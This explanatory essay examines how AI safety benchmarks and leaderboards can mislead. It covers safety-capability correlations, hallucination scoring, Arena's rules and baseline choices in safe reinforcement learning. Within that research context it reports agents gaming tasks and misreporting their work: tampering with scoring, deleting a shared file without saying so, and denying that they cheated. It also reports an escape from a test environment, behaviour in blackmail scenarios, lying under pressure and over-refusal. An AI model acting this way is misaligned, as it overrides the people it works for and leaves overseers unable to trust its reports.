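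In the example, the weights are 0.64 for knowledge, 0.64 for maths and 0.43 for reading. Reading gets less weight because it correlates at only 0.3 with each of the other tests, while those two correlate at 0.7 with each other. Model D's capability score is therefore 0.64 × 0.71 + 0.64 × 1.41 + 0.43 × 1.41 = 1.96. The component captures 63% of the variation in the three columns. In the real data, it captured 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models, so one number summarises most, but not all, of the differences in capability.

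Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score. It is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the example, the correlation with capability is 0.9 for the facts test and 0 for the jailbreak test. A developer who only trained a more capable model could expect to rise in the facts ranking but not in the jailbreak ranking.

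### The picture in 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average among chat models. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
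|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
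| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its correlation with capability suggests that a better score mostly reflects better reading. Ren and colleagues could estimate the computing power used to train 21 of the chat models, and most of these tests correlated with it about as strongly as with capability.

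A strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores also lets a developer score well without doing any safety work. On WMDP, larger models score worse because they know more dangerous biology, so a small model that knows little biology of any kind scores well.

Whether a safety score tracks capability can depend as much on the metric as on the topic. The Brier score, a popular measure of how well a model's confidence is calibrated, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Root-mean-square calibration error, another popular measure, had a correlation of only 0.20. The difference arises because the Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model reports 90% confidence on yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while another reports 60% and is right 60% of the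 time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.24 (lower is better).

Ren and colleagues also describe how Google DeepMind presented a capability-linked score as a safety metric for its Gemma models. The score came from the comparison set of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ contains ambiguous questions, and the comparison set supplies the information they leave out, which makes it close to ordinary reading comprehension. Scores on the comparison set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous questions.

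### Do the correlations only describe how past models were made?

The main objection is that a correlation across models depends on which models people happened to build. Newer models tended to have both more capability and more safety training, so the two could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation between capability and WMDP safety scores could also turn positive without any change to the test.

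Ren and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with capability among base models and −0.31 among chat models. The requests were the same, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant probably accounts for much of the difference. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability has even changed direction. In early studies, larger models did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but later and larger models did better.

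*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between knowledge and the success rate of attacks, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often where knowledge was higher. After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Something else that differs between models or languages, such as the amount of safety training, could therefore explain the original figure. However, the subtraction would also remove any protection that a model's capability gives it equally in every language, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of protection.

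Ren and colleagues accept that correlations can change, and say that researchers should measure them again as training methods develop. Their main defense of measurement is that without it, people could argue either way about whether stronger models would resist attacks better. In the results, an older test built from deliberately tricky sentences had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. This is a good reason to check a developer's claims about its current models, but a weaker reason to choose a research agenda for the next ten years, because the correlations may not last that long.

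### Does it matter if scale solves the problem?

Another objection is that a problem still counts as solved if scale solved it. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, even if the developer was only trying to build a stronger model.

Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that will remain in stronger models. They would count it as a success if a new technique made robustness rise with capability, since researchers could then move on to other problems. They add that more capability doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk, because progress that makes a model more truthful can also make it more useful to someone building a weapon. And if serious failures persist while a benchmark's scores improve, the benchmark doesn't measure those failures.

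The reply holds even if gains from scale are valuable, because a leaderboard that rewards a laboratory for an improvement it would have made anyway does nothing to encourage safety work. But people may rely on small, cheap models for years after larger ones have overcome a problem, and research that fixes the small ones would help those users in the meantime.

Some tests try to separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to say something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They then ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes about the same fact. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, while honesty compares the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that counted only correct answers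 to the neutral questions would therefore have favoured models trained with more compute and missed that they tended to lie more.

But MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of responses that are lies, and it doesn't count a response as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief on the question. A model that evaded every question would therefore get a perfect score. A small model with little knowledge also has fewer beliefs to contradict, which could explain part of the negative correlation.

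### The 2026 audit of agent benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues extended this kind of check to AI agents by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison uses the other three benchmarks and the 18 models that completed all three. The table shows how five of these models ranked, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge column ranks the models by specificity.

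| Model | R-Judge: clears harmless records | InjecAgent: ignores planted instructions | AgentHarm: doesn't complete harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | **1** |
| o3-mini | **1** | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | **1** | 13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Mistral-Large | 14 | 9 | 17 (tied) |

Each benchmark has a different winner, so a developer with several models could advertise whichever result suited it. The benchmarks can disagree and still be valid because they test different behaviour, but no single one can stand for "agent safety". AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, so Llama-3.1-8B's first place there may partly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals.

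Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across 18 models. The correlation across their first seven models was −0.64, which had suggested a trade-off between the two. But when they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, about what chance alone would produce. Even the 18-model correlation is fragile, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

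Many published correlations come from small samples. For example, *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models. If the two were unrelated, a sample of nine models would still show a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time.

Whether R-Judge seems to measure capability depends on the metric used to score the same answers. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, the headline metric, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and only 0.16 for specificity. F1 and balanced accuracy give credit for catching unsafe records, and a model can raise its F1 by always answering "unsafe". Specificity is calculated only from harmless records. Sample size also mattered, as specificity's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models.

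Wang and colleagues also tested the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. They combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, into one measure of capability. Across 21 models, this measure had a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour in the scenarios. Its correlation with success on ordinary customer-service tasks was +0.60 across 20 models. With 40 models, the correlation with safe behaviour was only −0.16, with an uncertainty range of −0.54 to +0.22. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that more capable models behave worse in these scenarios, nor does it support the idea that they automatically behave better.

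The best sign that a safety score measured something beyond knowledge came from AgentHarm. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the result suggests that they capture a shared tendency to refuse or comply, but it doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

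The audit has important limits. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs. They adjusted for capability using MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning on exam questions but not planning or tool use, so the adjustment misses some of what makes an agent capable. They also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they describe all the analyses as exploratory.

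### Is there one kind of safety?

A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding that safety tests measure different things. It collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each. Among the 134 models with complete results, a single factor explained 47% of the variation. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts, so a developer could trade a lower score on one benchmark for a higher score on another.

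Petrova and Burden (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, such as admitting errors and accepting correction, in realistic conversations that put them under pressure. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also found that a component calculated from some alignment tests predicted models' scores on others.

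The choice of tests could explain much of this disagreement. Petrova and Burden's scoring rewards answers that are both appropriate and helpful, so a model can't score higher just by being stricter. A shared factor could reflect capability, or it could arise because developers who work hard on one kind of safety also work hard on the rest. Size alone doesn't explain Petrova and Burden's ranking, in which Mistral Large 3 came last, just below Mistral Small 3.2.

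### What a high or a low correlation can show

A high correlation between safety and capability scores means that ranking models by safety gives readers little information they couldn't get from ranking the same models by capability. The safety test may be measuring capability, as the BBQ comparison set seems to do, or more capable models may really be safer in that respect. Comparing models can't show which explanation is right. A more direct check is to apply a safety method to one model and see whether its safety score improves while its capability stays the same.

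A low correlation with capability is even easier to misread. A safety test scored by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero, but it would measure nothing. A test that is too easy has a similar problem. With one jailbreak prompt in Wang and colleagues' audit, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the score couldn't distinguish between those 11.

A correlation near zero can also come from two real effects that cancel out. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones. Each of its 700 cases stops at a risky moment, such as a screen that asks for payment. The agent can take the safe action, take the unsafe action or do nothing relevant, for example by tapping an empty part of the screen. The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases but avoided the unsafe one in 90.5%, mostly because it failed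 to do anything relevant.

The published results make it possible to compare three definitions of safety and to see how much depends on AutoGLM. The table shows each definition's correlation with success on ordinary phone tasks. (These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and not just their order.)

| Definition of safety | All eight agents | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the unsafe action, for any reason | −0.01 | 0.70 |
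| Takes the safe action | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Chooses safely when it takes a relevant action | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Tang and colleagues report the 0.24 correlation and conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. But without AutoGLM, all three correlations are at least 0.70. Seven agents are too few to establish that ability does predict safe choices, especially since the three strongest come from large developers that may also do more safety training. The table does show that one agent too weak to cause harm can make a harmlessness score look independent of capability.

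Comparing models of similar capability avoids some of these problems. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose risky actions, found that Claude 4 Sonnet was much less inclined to do so than most models that users rated higher for general ability. Wang and colleagues tested three models with similar scores on the exam questions in blackmail and leaking scenarios. OpenAI's o3-mini acted safely in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Differences in knowledge can't explain a gap that large, so developers' training choices probably account for much of it. A ranking based on such a test could reward safety work that a capability ranking would miss.

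## What happens when the main leaderboard leaves safety out?

The faults of joint leaderboards have to be weighed against those of the usual alternative, a ranking of capability alone. Such a ranking can encourage unsafe behavior, even if it looks neutral about safety. On some tests, a model gets a higher capability score by bluffing or cheating, so a developer who trains for the score will get a model that bluffs and cheats more.

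### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They blame this partly on how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining to answer scores none. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

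The remedy is to take off *k* points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*,

which is positive only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the grader sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should decline. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula and would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds confidence. Some exams for people already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

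Kalai and colleagues want every question to include its confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher depends on the penalty. If the penalty is given, the same model can adjust and do well at every threshold. Researchers can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its right and wrong answers as the threshold changes.

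### Why change the main tests?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the many separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the main benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

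They contrast guessing with the habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of them.

Suppose two models, Careful and Bluffer, each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Careful declines to answer those 40 questions, while Bluffer guesses.

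| | Careful | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | **70** |
| Wrong answers | **0** | 30 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | **70** |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | **60** | −20 |
| Average of nine tests without a penalty and one with it | 60 | **61** |

Bluffer still wins after the field adds one test on which it does terribly. If two of ten tests were like this, Careful would lead by 60 to 52, so a few harsh tests could be enough to change the winner if everyone averaged them with the rest. They would have much less effect if developers could leave them out and advertise the other scores. Hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction", according to the 2025 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, which Kalai and colleagues quote.

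Penalties can also reward a model for never answering. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that answers everything and is right 80% of the time averages −1 per question. A program that always says "I don't know" scores 0 and ranks above it. This ranking makes sense where one mistake does as much harm as nine right answers do good, but not for most everyday questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user, so they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't cover other ways of showing doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

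Stating the penalty for wrong answers also risks teaching a model to decline only when a penalty is stated. Few users will ever state one, so the model could go on presenting guesses to them as fact while its test scores improve.

Changing the scoring wouldn't eliminate hallucination, because some of it comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They blame scoring only for later training's failure to correct these errors.

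### Does training for right answers produce more guessing?

The argument about scoring is theoretical, but some evidence comes from training that rewards a model whenever a program can confirm its answer, as with a maths result. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares models on factual questions before and after such training. In the table, accuracy and calibration error cover only questions that all the compared models of the same size attempted, and lower calibration error is better.

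| Models compared | Questions not attempted | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and its trained version | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5 → 10.0 | 0.598 → 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and its trained version | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4 → 17.1 | 0.591 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5 → 34.6 | 0.496 → 0.317 |

All three trained models attempted far more questions. The two Qwen models became no more accurate, so they mostly guessed at questions they had previously left unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate and better calibrated, though Tu and colleagues note that it did only modestly well on the additional questions it attempted.

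The reward may not be the direct cause in every case. Qwen models that had only learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning also left very few questions unanswered (102 and 76), so the reward added little. However, those examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen models may have learned its tendency to answer everything. The comparison supports the claim that rewarding only right answers can make a model guess more. But it concerns rewards in training, not leaderboards, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers trying to rank higher.

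### A capability index that penalises wrong answers

At least one prominent capability ranking now gives some credit for not guessing. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index added a test of whether models can recall facts without guessing. In version 5.0, accuracy on the index's factual test counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

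How much this discourages guessing depends on the definition of hallucination rate. Suppose it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model gets wrong or declines. A model that correctly answers the 500 questions it is sure of out of 1,000 and declines the rest earns 10 index points from this test, 5 for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating. If it also guesses at 100 more and gets 40 right, its total falls to 9.75. If it gets 60 right, the total rises to 10.15. So a guess raises the expected score only if it has a slightly better than even chance of being right, whereas any guess would raise it if only accuracy counted.

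The reform is partial, because another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions that Artificial Analysis still grades as right or wrong. A model that improved its non-hallucination score by 20 points would gain only one point on the index, though one point separated Claude Opus 5 from Claude Fable 5 in September 2026.

The Artificial Analysis index already includes a little safety, although many people treat it as a ranking of pure capability. 5% of the index comes from a test of office work in which an agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this test, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks.

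The Decision Index, a newer and more specialised ranking of models that choose between given options, goes further. Since Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in November 2026, a right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. One of its tests, based on exam questions, lets the model decline to answer and words that option in ten ways, which makes it harder to do well by learning a single phrase. But developers compete for attention mainly on the general index, which still gives most of its weight to finished tasks and right answers.

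### Rankings by popular vote

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests between 243 models and concluded that the rules favoured a few large companies.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best result raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone gave each version's score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. Real versions do differ, so choosing between them may also find a better model, but the published score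 doesn't show how much of the lead is luck.

Large companies also received more data. Google and OpenAI together got an estimated 39.6% of it, while 83 open-weight models got 29.7% combined. The data are valuable because developers can train models on the kinds of request that visitors make. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test drawn from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as fitting the model to the leaderboard, not as general improvement.

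Singh and several co-authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and that the study began after they noticed one of these models appearing less often than its rivals. When they raised the matter in November 2024, the organisers told them that some companies were testing several versions privately. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that large differences continued. They recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. They also praise the organisers' work and suggest that the problems may have grown gradually out of concessions to large companies.

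These findings are about access and don't show which kinds of answers win votes. Someone who asks for help with a scam will presumably vote for the model that helps, and many people may prefer an answer that flatters them. To measure either effect, researchers would have to compare votes for answers that refuse or flatter with votes for answers of the same quality that don't.

Dangerous requests are probably too rare to affect the vote ranking much. For its agent safety ranking, Arena drew 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技. That is 0.4%, though Arena may not have used every dangerous request it found. If dangerous requests account for a similar share of votes, a model could handle all of them badly and keep its rank. It would lose far more votes by refusing harmless requests, which are much more common. A vote-based ranking may therefore discourage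 over-refusal while giving developers little reason to prevent misuse.

A voter also judges only one answer from each model, but in Arena's safety test, models complied with an average of 15% of dangerous requests on a single try and 28.8% over five tries. So far the safety ranking has covered only open-weight models, so GPT, Claude and Gemini can appear on the vote ranking without appearing on the safety ranking.

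### Capability and cheating in late 2026

The leading models can rank differently on conduct than on capability. One benchmark in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. The table lists the results next to the models' ranks on the capability index from Artificial Analysis (2026). The cheating rates come from Gray Swan and, for Claude, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

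| Model | Capability rank, November 2026 | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **1** | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | **0.8** |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 8.0 |

Fable ranked first on capability, but readers couldn't tell from that ranking that it cheated about five times as often as Astra. Still, the full results don't suggest that the most capable models cheat most. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the two most capable models. InternetUA lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, but two closed models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

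*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests models for cheating. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting it.

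The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model would get 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Fable's 4.1% could reflect either pattern, and a company that wanted to deploy the model would need to know which. Small gaps may be due to chance, such as the one between Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family (1.1%). Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

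A low rate on these scenarios is also weak evidence of how models behave on harder tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July and found that all five cheated. Most of them wouldn't admit it when asked. That month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

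Cheating also distorts capability rankings. If a test checks only whether an agent produced the right answer, an agent that looked up the answer gets the same credit as one that worked it out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that more than a third of their passes involved cheating. Stern warnings reduced the cheating but didn't end it, and a few models cheated more after being warned. A developer who stopped its model from cheating could therefore rank lower on such a benchmark, just as Careful loses to Bluffer. Auditing the passes and counting only honest ones would fix this without a separate safety score.

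That remedy works only for unsafe behaviour that occurs during the test. A coding benchmark contains no requests for help with a chemical weapon, so a model's score would be the same whether or not its developer had worked on refusals. The capability ranking doesn't reward the unsafe behaviour in this case, but it gives developers no reason to work on preventing it. That reason would have to come from a separate or joint safety score.

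### How often do developers publish safety results?

Safety results can be added to a ranking only if they exist and identify the model, and often they don't. Kaiyom and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 published safety results for five language models without naming them, so nobody could add the results to a ranking. InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety still come from the developers' own tests.

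The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June. One category covers the risk assessments that companies had actually carried out on their leading models, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and reviews by outsiders. In that category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

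These grades reflect the quality of the testing as well as disclosure, so they don't measure the share of models released with safety results. A company that gets an F may still disclose some information. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba, for example, with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The institute also found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, a capability that many safety researchers watch closely.

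Despite their failing grades, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had models among the five strongest open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's capability index in September 2026.

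## How does the choice of baseline decide which safety method looks good?

Readers judge a method's safety result against the other rows of the table. The inventors of a method usually write the paper that introduces it, so they decide which rival methods to include as baselines, how much to tune each one, and which point on its safety-performance curve to report. Any of these decisions can change which method looks best, even if every number in the table is correct.

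Most safety methods have a setting that trades performance for safety, such as the cost threshold in safe reinforcement learning. Varying that setting produces a curve of performance against safety. In this invented example, researchers run two warehouse robots, Old and New, at four levels of caution. The score is deliveries minus collisions.

| Collisions per 100 runs | Old: deliveries | New: deliveries | Old: score | New: score |
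|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| 5 | 74 | 68 | 69 | 63 |
| 10 | 82 | 77 | 72 | 67 |
| 20 | 88 | 85 | 68 | 65 |

Old delivers more than New at every collision rate. But suppose New's inventors test it at 10 collisions and copy Old's result from an earlier paper that ran it at 2. New then looks better, 67 to 60. A safety threshold can also mislead when Old is reported at too high a collision rate. If at most 15 collisions count as safe and the table shows Old only at 20, Old fails and New wins by default. Someone who saw both curves would choose Old in either case.

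### How much tuning each rival gets

CRAX, the June 2026 robot benchmark, shows how much tuning can matter. Its main results put P3O and FOCOPS ahead of the other methods. Those results used general training settings from an existing toolkit, whose developers had tuned them for robots without safety limits. Tomilin and colleagues then changed these settings one at a time. On Point Push, where a robot pushes a block past hazards to a goal, the most important setting was the clip, which limits how far one update can change the policy. The clip has nothing to do with safety, and FOCOPS doesn't use it.

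| Method | Reward (clip 0.3) | Cost (clip 0.3) | Reward (clip 0.1) | Cost (clip 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 24.2 | – | – |

With the standard clip of 0.3, FOCOPS gets about twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but with a clip of 0.1, all three rival methods get more than FOCOPS. A paper introducing FOCOPS could therefore truthfully have reported a win by 50 to 25, and a paper introducing PPO-Lagrangian a win by 81 to 50. A fair comparison would tune FOCOPS too, since changing one of its own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in longer runs.

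Giving every method the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. Tomilin and colleagues also increased a bonus that encourages agents to vary their actions, which raised the other three methods' rewards to between 70 and 75 but cut FOCOPS's to 29.3. Settings that control how those three methods handle safety mattered less, changing reward by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Much of the apparent difference between safety methods may therefore come from ordinary engineering.

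Luck also affects the ranking. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and researchers repeat training with several seeds to see how much results vary. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. With three seeds, an average reward of 50 is compatible with anything from 30 to 70.

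A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The tuning results in the table also come from three seeds on Point Push, so they should be read with some caution. The jump to 81 is probably real, since it appeared in all three methods and a clip of 0.2 gave rewards in between. The remaining gap between 81 and a tuned FOCOPS is less certain, because with identical settings and equally long training, FOCOPS averaged 52.8 over three seeds and 64.3 over ten.

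Baselines may also lack small improvements that the new method has. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found it hard to tell why scores on the CARLA driving simulator had risen so fast, because the competing systems differed in both design and training data. They rebuilt TransFuser, a well-known baseline, and changed one part at a time. Replacing the part that passes camera and laser data to the planner raised its driving score from 39 to 43. Adding training views from a shifted and rotated camera then raised it to 49.

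Another system, Interfuser, already had a similar replacement part, but its inventors treated it as a minor detail. The improved baseline became TransFuser++, the agent that later gained so much from stopping early. It beat Interfuser by a large margin with one camera instead of four and about a quarter of the data. Scores varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. Still, it is easy to credit a paper's main idea with a gain that came from a detail the baseline lacked.

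Language model papers can also give the baseline fewer attempts. Tu and colleagues describe papers that allow a newly trained model many attempts at each question but the original model only one or a few. Suppose the original model solves a problem 30% of the time and the trained model 50%. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94.2% for the original model and 1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6% for the trained one. A paper that gave the trained model eight attempts and the original model one would report 99.6% against 30%, a gap of 69.6 points. With equal attempts, the gap is 20 points for one attempt each and 5.4 points for eight.

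Tu and colleagues found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared under equal conditions, but they also cite training methods whose gains seem hard to reproduce by sampling the original model more often. When they reran models on a mathematics contest, two models' scores differed from the published ones by 6 and 8 points, partly because the papers calculated scores differently.

### Beating a method that ignores safety

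Many safe reinforcement learning papers use an unconstrained agent, usually PPO, as a baseline. Having fewer safety violations than PPO proves very little, since a robot that never moved would also have fewer. PPO's reward is more useful as a rough guide to how much an agent can get when it ignores safety, but it also depends on tuning.

The alignment tax is the performance, speed or money given up to make a system safer. In CRAX's main results on Point Push, most of the apparent tax came from a poor setting. PPO earned 64.5 and PPO-Lagrangian 26.6, but with the lower clip, PPO-Lagrangian earned 81.2 within the cost limit, more than PPO had earned without a limit. The real tax is unknown because PPO might also have improved with the lower clip.

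A constrained method can also earn more reward than PPO. On the middle level of Point Goal, where a robot moves between goals, PPO earned a reward of 30.0 with a safety cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6. The constraint surely didn't create all that extra reward, so PPO probably learned the task badly.

A simple baseline that accounts for safety, such as PPOCost with its fixed penalty, is a harder test. On the hardest version of a task where a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit, PPOCost got slightly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian (887 compared with 844) and had about a tenth of the cost. On Point Push, however, its cost was six times the limit. Readers of a paper that compared PPO-Lagrangian only with PPO would not learn that a fixed penalty was enough for the first task but failed on the second.

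### A fairness test with 11,000 models

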